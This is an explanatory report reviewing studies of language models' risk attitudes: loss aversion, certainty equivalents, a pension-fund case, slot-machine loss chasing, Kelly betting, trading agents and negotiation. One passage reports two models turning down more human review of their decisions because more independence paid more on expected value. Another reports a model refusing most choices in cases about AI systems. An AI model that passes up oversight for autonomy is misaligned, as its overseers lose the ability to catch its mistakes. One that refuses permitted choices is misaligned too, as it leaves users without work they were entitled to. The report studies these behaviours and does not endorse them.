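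A firm can also more easily detect an agent that ignores the supply line. It can check past or simulated orders to see whether the agent buys less when more stock is already on the way, as Joo and colleagues did. For a model that passes this check, such as GPT-6.1 Terra, inconsistency may be the larger remaining risk, but nobody has yet measured it properly in the leading models of 2026. Joo and colleagues sampled each decision only once, so they could not separate the models' randomness from differences in demand.

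## Choosing between a sure amount and a gamble

A choice between a sure amount and a gamble with stated odds shows a model's attitude to risk more directly than an order for stock does, because the model has nothing to forecast. Measurements don't support the prediction that models are loss-averse. The prediction was plausible because people give losses about twice the weight of equal gains, and models learn from what people write.

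### Estimates of loss aversion

In lottery tests from August 2025, Wang, Lin and colleagues estimated loss aversion in seven models at between 0.01 and 4.0, compared with 2.63 in the human study they used as a reference. Several of these estimates are unreliable because the formula fitted the choices badly or the estimate was at the limit of the permitted range. The three without either problem are 0.57 for Mistral-7B, 1.21 for Qwen2.5-32B and 1.50 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, all well below the human figure. An estimate below 1 means that a model weighs losses less than gains, so Mistral-7B weighed losses less and the other two weighed them more.

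Two tests of the same model can also disagree. Corazzini and colleagues tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-32B and estimated its loss aversion at 1.54, not far from the 1.21 that Wang, Lin and colleagues found. But their estimates for gains conflict. Corazzini and colleagues found a value exponent of 1.06 and almost no distortion of probabilities, while Wang, Lin and colleagues found an exponent of 0.60. For an even chance of 20 dollars or nothing, the Corazzini estimates imply a certainty equivalent (CE) of about 10.4 dollars, which is slightly risk-seeking. The Wang and Lin estimates imply about 6.1 dollars, which is more cautious than the median student of 1992. One possible reason is that the formula Wang, Lin and colleagues used has no separate parameter for how consistently a model chooses. A lower exponent shrinks the differences between options, so erratic answers can lower the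 estimated exponent.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also replaced the numerical odds with words. They offered each model the same prize at various stated odds to find the percentage it treated as equivalent to a phrase such as "somewhat unlikely". They then rewrote the lotteries using the phrases closest to the original odds. Most models' value exponents changed little, but their loss aversion and probability weighting changed considerably. Mistral-7B's estimates sometimes reached the edge of the permitted range, while Qwen2.5-32B's were steadier. The phrases matched the original odds only approximately, which may explain some of the change. Still, a loss-aversion estimate from numerical lotteries may not hold for a purchasing report, which will probably describe a delay as "likely" rather than 80 per cent probable.

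Researchers can measure loss aversion only with bets that combine a possible gain and a possible loss. If every outcome is a loss, loss aversion $\lambda$ multiplies the value of both options. Suppose the two options have losses of weighted size $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the chooser picks the option it values more. The chance of choosing A is then

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\lambda(\ell_B-\ell_A)}}$$

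The answers depend only on the product $\beta\lambda$, so a chooser with a loss aversion of 2 gives the same answers as one who has a loss aversion of 1 but is twice as consistent.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) estimated loss aversion in nine models. In June 2026, the models were offered even chances of winning one amount or losing another, with stakes from 20p to £12. The estimates ran from 0.88 to 1.59, but the highest and lowest are unreliable. Llama 4 Maverick, at 1.59, took 32 per cent of the gambles that averaged more than the alternative and 23 per cent of those that averaged less, and no version of the formula described its choices well. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, scored 0.88 and took more than half of the gambles that averaged less. The other seven models scored between 1.03 and 1.19. At 1.19, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would need to win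 about £1.20 to risk losing £1 on an even bet, whereas the median student in 1992 wanted to win about twice the amount at risk.

Five of the nine models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5) mostly chose the option with the higher expected value. They took at least 94 per cent of the gambles that paid more on average than the sure option and at most 10 per cent of those that paid less. When the averages were equal, most models took the sure option, which did not lower their expected payoff.

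The harmless habit of refusing even bets can produce a precise but meaningless estimate of loss aversion. In a stock-trading version of the test, GPT-5 nano accepted every bet whose possible gain exceeded its possible loss and refused every bet where the two were equal. The formula gave a loss aversion of 1.106, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.101 to 1.115. But the smallest ratio of gain to loss above 1 in the test was 1.11, as in a gain of 10 per cent against a loss of 9 per cent. If the model values money in proportion to its amount, any loss aversion from just above 1 to 1.11 would explain all its choices. Marks and Vollberg therefore advise against interpreting the number.

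The models also rated how good or bad each outcome would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. When they rated outcomes one at a time, eight of the nine generally rated gains as more intense than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of 6 to 12 pounds at about +50 and losses of the same size at about −25. But its choices weighted gains and losses almost equally, with a loss aversion of 1.04, so a firm could learn little from these ratings about how the model bets.

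### Reasoning and conversational models

Models may fall into recognizable types even if they don't share one human-like attitude to losses. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same choices to 20 models and 360 people in the United States. They compared each model with the people and with an imaginary chooser that always takes the higher expected payoff, by correlating choice frequencies across all versions of the questions.

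The three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the payoff maximizer. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers classed as conversational, had correlations below 0.5. None of the seven closely resembled people, and the highest correlation with people was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Smaller open models split into the same two groups.

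All the questions came from three pairs of gambles:

| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.0 and 32.6 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 and 0.8 |

The researchers also turned each pair into losses, reversed the order of the options and varied whether the model had to explain itself. This made 324 questions per model, but three comparisons are enough to answer every question with stated odds correctly. In the first pair, choosing the worse option lowers the expected payoff by about 1 per cent. In the second, someone who takes the certain 3,500 gives up 500 on average, which may be reasonable in exchange for certainty. A low correlation with the payoff maximizer therefore doesn't prove that a model made bad decisions. People's correlation with it was only 0.14,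 probably because the researchers chose pairs on which people tend to depart from expected value.

Three pairs are also too few to determine a model's attitude to risk. Fitting one version of prospect theory to GPT-5.1's choices gave a value exponent of 0.87, which suggests caution about gains. Another version gave 1.33, which suggests the opposite, yet both predicted the choices almost perfectly. The loss-aversion estimates are even less meaningful because none of the pairs combined a gain with a loss. When the odds were stated, these estimates were 1,000 for GPT-5.1, 0.01 for GPT-4.1 and 66 for the people. Ge and colleagues recognized this problem and based their main analysis on a different formula. Their evidence that reasoning and conversational models choose differently is much stronger than their evidence for any of these parameter values.

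Conversational models were more sensitive than reasoning models to the order of the options and to whether a question described gains or losses. They also appeared more sensitive than people to the gain or loss wording, but the measure can make people look more consistent than they are because it uses the share of the whole group that chose each option. If half the group chose A in both the gain and loss versions, the group would score as perfectly consistent, even if every member had switched because of the wording.

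Most models chose more like a payoff maximizer when asked to add one sentence of explanation, although Claude Haiku 4.5 chose less like one. Asking for a brief mathematical explanation usually helped less. A firm that tells an agent to give its reasons may therefore also change the agent's decisions.

### Stated odds and past outcomes

Businesses rarely receive exact odds, so they must infer the chances from sales records, delivery dates and returns. Ge and colleagues imitated this by replacing the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn at random from the same gamble. They call the resulting change in behaviour the description–history gap.

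When they saw histories, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to the payoff maximizer, Gemini-2.5-Pro moved away from it somewhat, and the leading conversational models moved much further away. Smaller open reasoning models also had large gaps, so not all reasoning models handle raw records well. People, by contrast, came closer to the payoff maximizer when they saw histories.

Choosing differently after seeing a history of payoffs than after being told the odds isn't always a mistake, because a sample can favour a different option than the true odds do. In the first pair of gambles, option A is slightly better on average, but about 46 per cent of 20-payoff histories would favour option B by chance. A chooser who relies on one of those histories would be right to switch to B, so a firm should score an agent against the data it received rather than odds that only the tester knows. Chance differences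 in the samples can't explain the whole gap, though, because both types of model saw histories from the same gambles.

The gap matters most for a firm that chooses a conversational model based on a test with stated odds. In the newsvendor experiments, for instance, the prompt gave the distribution of demand, which a real buyer has to estimate from past sales.

### Token gambles and higher stakes

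Newer models have continued to move towards risk neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues measured the certainty equivalent (CE) of an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing in successive OpenAI models. The CE was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which counts as neutral on this price list. GPT-4.1 was almost exactly as cautious on this gamble as the median student in the 1992 study, whose parameters imply a CE of 7.5.

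OpenAI's smaller models changed less steadily. The smallest became more cautious at first, with its CE falling from 8.97 to 7.06 by GPT-5.4, then returned to within half a token of neutral at GPT-5.6. Among the newest models, Claude Opus 5 is the least stable even when the prompt stays the same. Its CE had a spread of 0.31 tokens over repeated runs, compared with about 0.03 or less for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6.

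Neutrality over tokens doesn't carry over to large sums of money. In another test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which the researchers raised in steps from 10 dollars to 10 million. At the top, the model chose between a sure amount and an even chance of 5 or 15 million dollars. The approximate risk premiums were:

| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | Sure amount equal to the largest gamble |
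|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | −8% | $9.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −5% | −15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | −5% | −15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −10% | −24% | $7.6 million |

Llama 4 Maverick and the small Qwen3-8B stayed within 4 per cent of risk-neutral at every level. Claude Sonnet 5 was risk-neutral when the stakes were tokens, but gave up about a tenth of the expected value when the stakes were 10 dollars, even though the dollar prompt stated that value.

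It can be sensible for a person to become more cautious as the stakes rise. Someone with 200,000 dollars in savings who values every doubling of wealth equally would accept about 8.7 million for certain in place of the gamble between 5 and 15 million, a premium of −13 per cent. The same person would want almost exactly 10 dollars in place of the gamble between 5 and 15 dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol shows a broadly similar pattern.

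A large company has much less reason to be cautious. With the same attitude to risk and a billion dollars of wealth, it would give up only about 12,000 dollars to avoid the larger gamble, while the four models in the table would give up between 800,000 and 2.4 million dollars. The prompt did not include anyone's wealth, so the models could not tell the two cases apart. But a firm that tests an agent on small purchases and then lets it negotiate large contracts should expect more caution than the test showed.

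### Choosing for someone else

Mikaelson and colleagues also changed who would receive the tokens. The model chose for itself, for another AI system or for a person whose preferences it had to estimate. Five of nine models were more cautious for a person than for themselves:

| Model | CE for itself | CE for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
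| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |

Llama 4 Maverick was slightly risk-seeking when choosing for itself and about risk-neutral when choosing for a person, so it was more cautious for a person but not risk-averse. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B showed no meaningful difference between choosing for themselves and choosing for a person.

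The model had to estimate what someone else would want, so the task partly measured its beliefs about other people. Most people are somewhat risk-averse, so a shift towards caution is a better guess than no shift. By that standard, GPT-5.6 Sol's unchanged answer is less accurate than Kimi K3's, even though Sol's is closer to expected value. When the researchers added that each token was worth 10 dollars to the person, Gemini 3.8 Flash became more cautious by another 0.67 tokens and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.25, while Kimi K3 moved slightly back towards the gamble and GPT-5.6 Sol still didn't change.

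None of these token tests named a company as the beneficiary. When an employee asks an agent to choose a supplier, the agent is talking to a person, but the firm takes the gain or loss. A model that adapts to the individual in the conversation could therefore be too cautious for the firm.

### The pension fund

The same researchers wrote 13 more realistic cases, six about topics such as farming and medicine and seven about an AI system's own resources and powers. Most models stayed near risk neutrality in most cases. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13, with premiums below −20 per cent. It was most risk-averse when the choice concerned its own autonomy or reach. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse in only one case, which involved a pension fund.

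In one scenario, the model plays the role of a senior manager at a fund that holds the retirement savings of public school teachers. It must put the portfolio into one of two investments. Harbour Index will return a fixed rate every year for ten years. Meridian Growth has an even chance of returning 12 or 2 per cent a year. The researchers varied Harbour's rate to find the point at which each model switched from one investment to the other.

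They treated 7 per cent as the neutral point because it is the average of 12 and 2, but returns compound. Over ten years, 100 dollars grows to 311 dollars at 12 per cent and to 122 dollars at 2 per cent, an average of 216 dollars. A fixed rate of 8.0 per cent produces the same amount. A manager who is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 7 per cent is therefore already somewhat cautious about the final sum, and one who accepts 5 per cent gives up about a quarter of the expected savings.

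When Harbour offered 6 per cent, Opus 5 calculated that Meridian would leave more money on average but still chose Harbour. It wrote that pensions are fixed promises, so a shortfall could mean lower benefits or higher contributions, while teachers would gain little from a surplus. It also wrote that a manager with a duty to act in the teachers' interest could not justify risking their savings on a single 50-50 gamble. It would have split the money if the rules had allowed that.

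At 5 per cent, Opus 5 chose differently in different runs. In one it took Harbour for much the same reasons, adding that good and bad luck can't average out in a single decade-long bet. In another it took Meridian, pointing out that pension funds typically assume returns of 6.5 to 7 per cent, so Harbour's 5 per cent "guarantees underperformance against the fund's obligations". It also argued that Meridian was better even for a very cautious investor.

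That last argument contains an error. Both replies measured caution with a standard utility function of final wealth $W$:

$$u(W)=\frac{W^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

A chooser with $r=0$ is risk-neutral, and a higher $r$ means more caution. (At $r=1$ the function becomes the logarithm.) For each value of $r$, there is a fixed annual rate that is exactly as good as Meridian over the ten years:

| Caution ($r$) | Fixed rate equal to Meridian |
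|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% |
| 1 | 6.9% |
| 2 | 5.8% |
| 5 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 2.8% |

In the run that chose Meridian, Opus 5 gave a rate of 5.9 per cent for $r=10$ and concluded that Meridian beat Harbour's 5 per cent under any reasonable level of caution. But 5.9 per cent is correct only for a single year. Over ten years at the same unknown rate, the figure is 2.8 per cent, so an investor with $r=10$ should choose Harbour, as should anyone with $r$ above about 2.8. The run that chose Harbour used an $r$ of about 5 and reached the correct conclusion. A reader who judged the two replies by their confidence and detail could easily have trusted the wrong one.

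The other two models gave shorter answers. GPT-5.6 Sol took Harbour at 5.5 per cent because a decade at 2 per cent would threaten the teachers' retirement. Gemini 3.8 Flash took Harbour in some runs. In another it took Meridian, giving the same reason as Opus 5, that 5 per cent is less than pension funds usually assume. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reveal how a model reached its choice.

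The prompt left out the most important fact, which is how much the fund owes. Suppose the manager's sole aim is to avoid a shortfall. If the fund needs 5 per cent a year to pay its pensions, the manager should choose Harbour, because its 5 per cent return is certain to be enough, while Meridian has an even chance of falling short. If the fund needs 7 per cent, the manager should choose Meridian, because Harbour is certain to fall short and Meridian may not. Neither a cautious model nor a risk-neutral one can give the right answer without that information.

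### Whether risk neutrality is an improvement

A risk-neutral agent suits a retailer whose gains and losses even out over thousands of orders. One of the 13 cases looks like a gamble but has a similar structure. In it, a health official chooses between a treatment that gives patients 8.5 more years on average and one that gives half of them 15 more years and the other half 2. With thousands of patients, the average result of the second treatment is almost certain. The official may still object to it because half the patients would die early, but that objection is more about fairness between patients than about risk.

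In another case, the model advises a regional government during a drought. One crop yields 4 tonnes a hectare, and the other has an even chance of yielding 7 tonnes or 1. Now suppose the safe crop yields 3.5 tonnes instead of 4, every farm in the region gets the same result, and the region needs 3 tonnes a hectare to feed itself. A risk-neutral adviser would pick the second crop to gain half a tonne a hectare on average, and would accept an even chance of a severe food shortage. The main reason to be careful is that some losses are much harder to recover from than others, and the average doesn't reflect this.

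Newer models appear to pay less attention to such details. Mikaelson and colleagues compared two generations of models on 21 tests. After allowing for the size and spread of each gamble, they found that the story around it changed GPT-4o's choices in 10 tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13. The story changed the choices of their successors, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, only in the pension case. The researchers also had two other models read the explanations given for the choices. When the OpenAI models followed expected value, 35 per cent of GPT-4o's explanations ignored the story, compared with 93 per cent of GPT-5.6's. Most older models had calculated the expected value even when they chose against it, so better arithmetic does not explain the change.

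Many of the stories mention no duty, so a model that ignores the story isn't necessarily ignoring a duty. The researchers also wrote cases that stated a consequence of the bad outcome, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank. In those cases the models' choices departed from expected value and hardly changed when the researchers reworded the question. So at least some models respond to a limit that the prompt states. The greater danger is that the prompt leaves out a limit an experienced manager would know about, such as a loan agreement that requires a minimum cash balance.

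Expected value can also be the wrong measure of a good choice. In one of the cases about AI systems, the model chose between two rules for its own work. The first let it make a fixed number of every 100 decisions without human review. The second gave it an even chance of making 80 or only 10 without review, an average of 45. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a fixed 34 because 45 is more. Opus 5 accepted a fixed 14 and wrote that human review catches mistakes it might not notice. The models were never told that more independence was desirable. A firm that wants its purchasing agent supervised would prefer Opus 5's answer, although the test records it as extreme risk aversion.

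Claude Opus 5.5 refused 33 per cent of calls in the cases about human affairs and 70 per cent in those about AI systems, so the researchers left it out of their main comparison. Its predecessor, Opus 5, refused none of its 17,750 calls. Refusing to choose can also harm a business, because an agent that won't choose between two suppliers leaves the firm without stock, just as one that orders nothing does.

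A neutral agent may also suit a company but not a private customer. Marks and Vollberg cite Robinhood, a trading platform that lets customers authorize AI agents to trade for them. A neutral agent would accept an even chance of gaining 100 dollars or losing 60, because the bet has an expected value of 20 dollars. A customer who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains would refuse it, and may be upset that the agent accepted. If the customer understands the odds and still dislikes the bet, the agent has chosen poorly for that customer, even though its arithmetic was correct.

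Some of what these tests record as a model's attitude to risk may be its guess about what the owner wants. In cases such as the drought, Mikaelson and colleagues found that most of the instability came from one added sentence, which told the model to maximize the quantity in question. Without that sentence, the model had to infer whether the goal was the largest average harvest or enough food in a bad year.

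## Betting again after a loss

The token and pension gambles ended after one choice. When a model bets repeatedly from one balance, each result changes the share of the balance that the next bet puts at risk. A player who starts with 100 dollars and stakes 10 dollars a round risks 10 per cent of the balance on the first bet. After eight straight losses, the same 10 dollars is half of what remains. Loss chasing, which means raising the stake to win back earlier losses, empties the balance much faster. A player who doubles the stake after each loss bets 10, 20 and then 40 dollars, and after losing all three bets has 30 dollars left, too little for the next stake of 80.

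Maximizing expected value is a poor way to size repeated bets, even favourable ones. Suppose a coin has a 60 per cent chance of heads, and heads wins the amount staked. Each dollar staked gains 20 cents on average, so a player who maximizes expected value stakes everything every time. After ten rounds the expected balance is 6.2 times the starting amount, but the player has only a 0.6 per cent chance of having any money left. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) makes the same argument for a coin that is only slightly favourable.

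The Kelly criterion, from 1956, instead picks the share of the balance that makes money grow fastest in the long run. If a bet wins with probability $p$ and a win earns $r$ dollars per dollar staked, that share is

$$f^*=\frac{rp-(1-p)}{r}$$

For a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time and pays even money, the balance grows fastest when the bettor stakes 20 per cent of it on heads each round. It then typically grows by about 2 per cent a round. At 40 per cent the balance slowly shrinks, although every bet is still favourable. People also find it hard to choose the right stake. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017), 61 finance students and young professionals bet on such a coin, and 18 of them staked everything on a single flip. Quite a few said afterwards that raising the stake after a loss was the best strategy.

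### A slot machine that loses money

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six language models a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30 per cent of the time. Each bet therefore lost 10 per cent of the stake on average. The Kelly formula for bet size gives a negative result, so the best choice is not to play.

Each game began with 100 dollars and ended when the model stopped or ran out of money. In half the games every bet was 10 dollars, and in the other half the model chose its own stake, from 5 to 100 dollars. The researchers also tested all 32 combinations of five additions to the prompt: an instruction to set its own target, an instruction to maximize its reward, a hint about a hidden pattern, the payout, and the odds. Each model played 1,600 games with each type of bet.

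Three measures describe the betting. They all use $r_t$, the stake in round $t$ as a share of the balance:

$$\text{aggression}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\min(r_t,1)\qquad \text{loss chasing}=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{t\in L}\max\left(0,\frac{r_{t+1}-r_t}{r_t}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of rounds and $L$ is the set of losing rounds after which the model bet again. The third measure, extreme betting, is the share of rounds in which the model bet at least half its balance. Suppose a model bets 10 of its 100 dollars, loses, and then bets 45 of the remaining 90. The share of its balance that it bets rises from 10 to 50 per cent, so its aggression is 0.3, its loss chasing is 4 and its extreme betting is 0.5.

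The loss-chasing measure can be positive even when a model isn't chasing losses. If a model with 100 dollars bets 10, loses, and bets 10 again, it scores 0.11 because the same bet is now a larger share of its balance. Random changes in the stake also raise the score, since the formula counts increases but treats decreases as zero. After a single loss, the share staked rose by 58 per cent on average when models chose the stake and by 10 per cent when bets were fixed, so the shrinking balance explains only a small part of the rise. But the share also rose by 28 per cent after a win, so losing doesn't account for all of the increase after a loss.

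Bankruptcy was rare with fixed bets and much more common when the models chose the stake:

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed 10-dollar bets | Bankrupt, own stake | Average loss per game, own stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | 7 dollars |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | 11 dollars |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | 17 dollars |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 27 dollars |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 52 dollars |
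| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 60 dollars |

The bankruptcy rate doesn't fully measure how much a model loses. Claude 3.5 Haiku went bankrupt less than half as often as Gemini-2.5-Flash but lost almost twice as much, because it played an average of 28 rounds per game and Gemini played four. About two-fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies happened on a large first bet, which can't be loss chasing because the model had not yet lost anything.

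Lee and colleagues use "addiction" in their title only for behaviour that resembles the clinical signs of problem gambling, and they don't suggest that a model feels craving or withdrawal. They didn't test human players, so their results don't show whether these models gamble worse than people do.

### Larger bets or more of them

The comparison in the table is uneven because a model making 10-dollar bets needs at least ten losses to go bankrupt, while a model that can stake 100 dollars needs only one. Lee and colleagues therefore gave three closed models the same maximum bet under both rules, at 10, 30, 50 and 70 dollars. Under the fixed rule the model had to stake the maximum every round, and under the other rule it could stake less. Free choice still led to more bankruptcies at every maximum, by 7 to 45 percentage points on average, so larger permitted bets can't explain the difference.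 At 70 dollars, Gemini went bankrupt in 62 per cent of games with free choice and 20 per cent without it, although its average stake was lower when it could choose.

The control doesn't rule out longer play as the cause. In those games Gemini played about six rounds when it could choose the stake and three when it couldn't. With a fixed 70-dollar stake, GPT-4o mini declined to bet at all in 64 per cent of games and never bet again after a first loss. When it could choose the stake, it always placed a first bet and always bet again after a first loss. When the researchers compared games up to the same total amount staked, the gap narrowed but didn't disappear.

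The prompt also had a large effect. The matched games used all five prompt additions at once, but with the plain prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt under either rule.

A further experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B added one freedom at a time:

| Who sets the stake | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game, at 70 dollars | 2% | 18% | 1.0 |
| The model, once, up to 70 dollars | 5% | 45% | 1.9 |
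| The model, every round, up to 70 dollars | 85% | 100% | 15.9 |
| The model, every round, up to 100 dollars | 80% | 100% | 15.1 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that bankruptcy rises because the model can choose a new stake after a loss, and so can chase its losses. But the model also played eight times as many rounds when it could revise its stake, and in a losing game that alone can lead to bankruptcy. A player who always staked a third of the opening balance and never stopped would be bankrupt by round 15 in 69 per cent of games. Most of the rise in bankruptcies from 5 to 85 per cent could therefore come from failing to stop, without any increase in the stake. Being able to bet less after a loss may even have helped to keep the model playing, since its average stake was 31 dollars when it could revise it, compared with 37 dollars when it chose only once.

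The two explanations suggest different safeguards for a firm. A limit on each payment would restrain an agent that doubles its advertising budget after a failed campaign. It would do little to restrain an agent that keeps paying for small campaigns that don't work. That agent needs a limit on total spending or a rule for when to stop.

### Profit goals that moved

The same six models also played an investment game. Each round they could stop or choose one of three gambles that lose money on average, ranging from an even chance of a small win to a slim chance of a large one. When the prompt had the model set its own profit goal, the bankruptcy rate rose from about 19 to 36 per cent. Almost all of the increase came from the four closed models, whose rate rose by 24.5 percentage points. The two open models' rate rose by 2 points, which could be due to chance. Telling the models to maximize the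 reward had no clear effect on its own.

Models with a goal also chose the riskiest gamble more often, in 38 to 42 per cent of decisions compared with 26 to 32 per cent without one. This can be reasonable, because someone with 100 dollars who must reach 500 in a losing game has a better chance with a few bold bets than with many small ones. But models with a goal often didn't stop, because they raised their target during play. This happened in about half the games with a goal prompt, or in 25 to 37 per cent by a stricter count that included only goals the models had stated outright. At a balance of 200 dollars, for example, GPT-4o mini aimed for at least 500 "to provide a substantial buffer for future rounds".

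### Telling the models the odds

Some slot-machine prompts gave both the payout and the odds, which together imply that each bet loses 10 per cent on average. In the four models analysed, bankruptcy rates were about 5 to 8 percentage points lower with these prompts than with others that had the same number of additions. Even so, 42 per cent of games ended in bankruptcy when the prompt had four additions that included both figures.

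A blunter instruction helped more. Lee and colleagues told five models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once would maximize expected value. This cut the average gap between betting with self-chosen stakes and betting with fixed stakes from 22 to 8 percentage points. When the models chose the stake, Gemini's bankruptcies fell from 32 to 2 per cent and Gemma's from 15 to 0. LLaMA's fell from 82 to 47 per cent, so it often kept playing despite the instruction. The two GPT models never went bankrupt with or without the instruction. Because the instruction tells the models the best choice, the test measures whether they follow advice rather than whether they can recognize a losing game themselves.

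### Risk signals inside two models

The researchers could examine the internal activity of the two open models, Gemma and LLaMA. They fitted a formula that predicts how aggressively a model will bet from its activity just before the decision, after removing the effects of the balance and the round number. On slot-machine games left out of the fitting, the formula explained 17 per cent of the variation for Gemma and 11 per cent for LLaMA. For Gemma, a basic record of the game explained 14 per cent, and combining the two explained 20 per cent, a modest gain for a firm that already logs its agent's bets. The formula also has to be fitted separately for each game, because one fitted to the slot machine failed on another game.

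These results are correlational, so they show that the activity contains information about risk but not that it causes the bets. To test causation, Lee and colleagues measured the difference in activity between rounds with unusually bold bets and rounds with unusually cautious ones, then added or removed that difference while the model played. Adding it raised the bets, and removing it lowered Gemma's average stake from 6.6 to 2.8 per cent of its balance and LLaMA's from 21 to 16 per cent. Changing the activity that their predictive formula relied on hardly affected the bets, so a signal that predicts risky betting may be no use for preventing it. The direct test is better evidence than the correlations, but it doesn't show the steps by which a model chooses a stake, and for LLaMA the researchers compared the added activity with only five random changes.

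### Betting, trading and budgeting in 2026

All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and tests of newer models use different tasks. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had five leading models of early 2026 bet on a full season of English football at real bookmakers' odds. The models had to bet on each of 120 match days, but could stake as little as a penny. All five lost money on average, with losses ranging from 8 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 90 per cent for Kimi K2.5, and 6 of the 25 runs ended in bankruptcy.

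The models seem to have lost money mainly because their forecasts were less accurate than the bookmakers' odds and many runs mishandled the stakes, rather than because they chased losses. In seven runs, the model wrote code for the Kelly formula for sizing bets but never used it to place one. One Kimi K2.5 run ended with an accidental bet of 98 per cent of its remaining money on a single match. The two strongest models sometimes reduced their bets instead of chasing losses. After a series of losses, one run of Claude Opus 4.6 cut its stakes from 25 to 15 per cent of the Kelly amount. One run of GPT-5.4 decided that it couldn't beat the market and bet pennies for the rest of the season.

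Moving out of stocks after losses can also be expensive. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, trade in replays of three periods of the US stock market. In the 2020 crash, the agents had 69 per cent of their money in stocks at the market's peak and 14 per cent at its lowest point. By the end of June, when most of the recovery had already happened, they had only 42 per cent in stocks.

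*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found a pattern closer to the human one in simulated markets, where agents tended to sell shares that had gained and keep those that had lost. Wang's agents tended to sell the stocks furthest below their highest price of the past year. Both findings can be true, because a stock can be well below its yearly high and still be worth more than the agent paid for it.

Agents that manage a budget also seem more likely to be cautious than to escalate. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* tested nine models in a 90-day buying simulation. All nine bought less than the fixed rule did, by 5 to 42 per cent, and the runs that bought less earned less.

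In deployed agents, the user's settings and instructions may affect the size of a bet more than recent losses do. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, studied agents that traded with borrowed money from June to August 2026. Most of the money was simulated, but the prices were real. How much an agent borrowed depended mainly on a risk slider set by its user and on any level of borrowing named in the user's written strategy. No other measured factor, including recent profit or loss, had a comparable effect. The typical position was five times the money behind it, in calm and turbulent markets alike. Agents often wrote down how far the price could move before the exchange would forcibly close the position, but this didn't make them more careful. The exchange forcibly closed 5.8 per cent of the positions with such a note and 1.2 per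 cent of the others.

Evidence conflicts on whether a limit written in the prompt is enough. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six models traded on a real prediction market for 57 days with 10,000 dollars each. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) reports that the models frequently ignored the prompt's guidance on risk, and that only limits built into the software held, such as a rule that no more than 15 per cent of the money could go into any one market. Like the spending caps in the supply-chain games, this rule limited single decisions but didn't prevent a run of bad ones, and the accounts of the two lowest-ranked models still fell 31 per cent from their peak. In Wang's tests, however, GPT-5.6 Luna followed a rule in the prompt to keep at least 30 per cent in cash when the market looked uncertain or weak. The rule lowered its share in stocks by 30 percentage points on average and its largest fall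 from a peak by 9 points. A rule with a number and a clear condition may be easier to follow than general advice to be careful.

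## Negotiating prices

Unlike a bettor, who has to accept the odds, a negotiator helps set the price, so a mistake by one side usually profits the other.

### The range of possible agreement

A reservation price is the worst price at which a buyer or seller will still agree. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, used the sale of a house with an asking price of 240,000 dollars. The seller would accept no less than 225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than 235,000, but each knew only their own limit. Any price between the limits is better for both than no sale, so these prices make up the range of possible agreement. If the price is $P$ and the limits are $r_s$ for the seller and $r_b$ for the buyer, the two gains always add up to the width of the range:

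$$(P-r_s)+(r_b-P)=r_b-r_s$$

At 228,500 dollars, the seller gains 3,500 and the buyer 6,500. A higher price would only move money from the buyer to the seller, so no single price within the range is correct. Two outcomes are clearly mistakes: a deal outside the range, because one side would have done better to walk away, and a failure to agree when a range exists. But an agent can avoid both mistakes and still get very little of the total gain.

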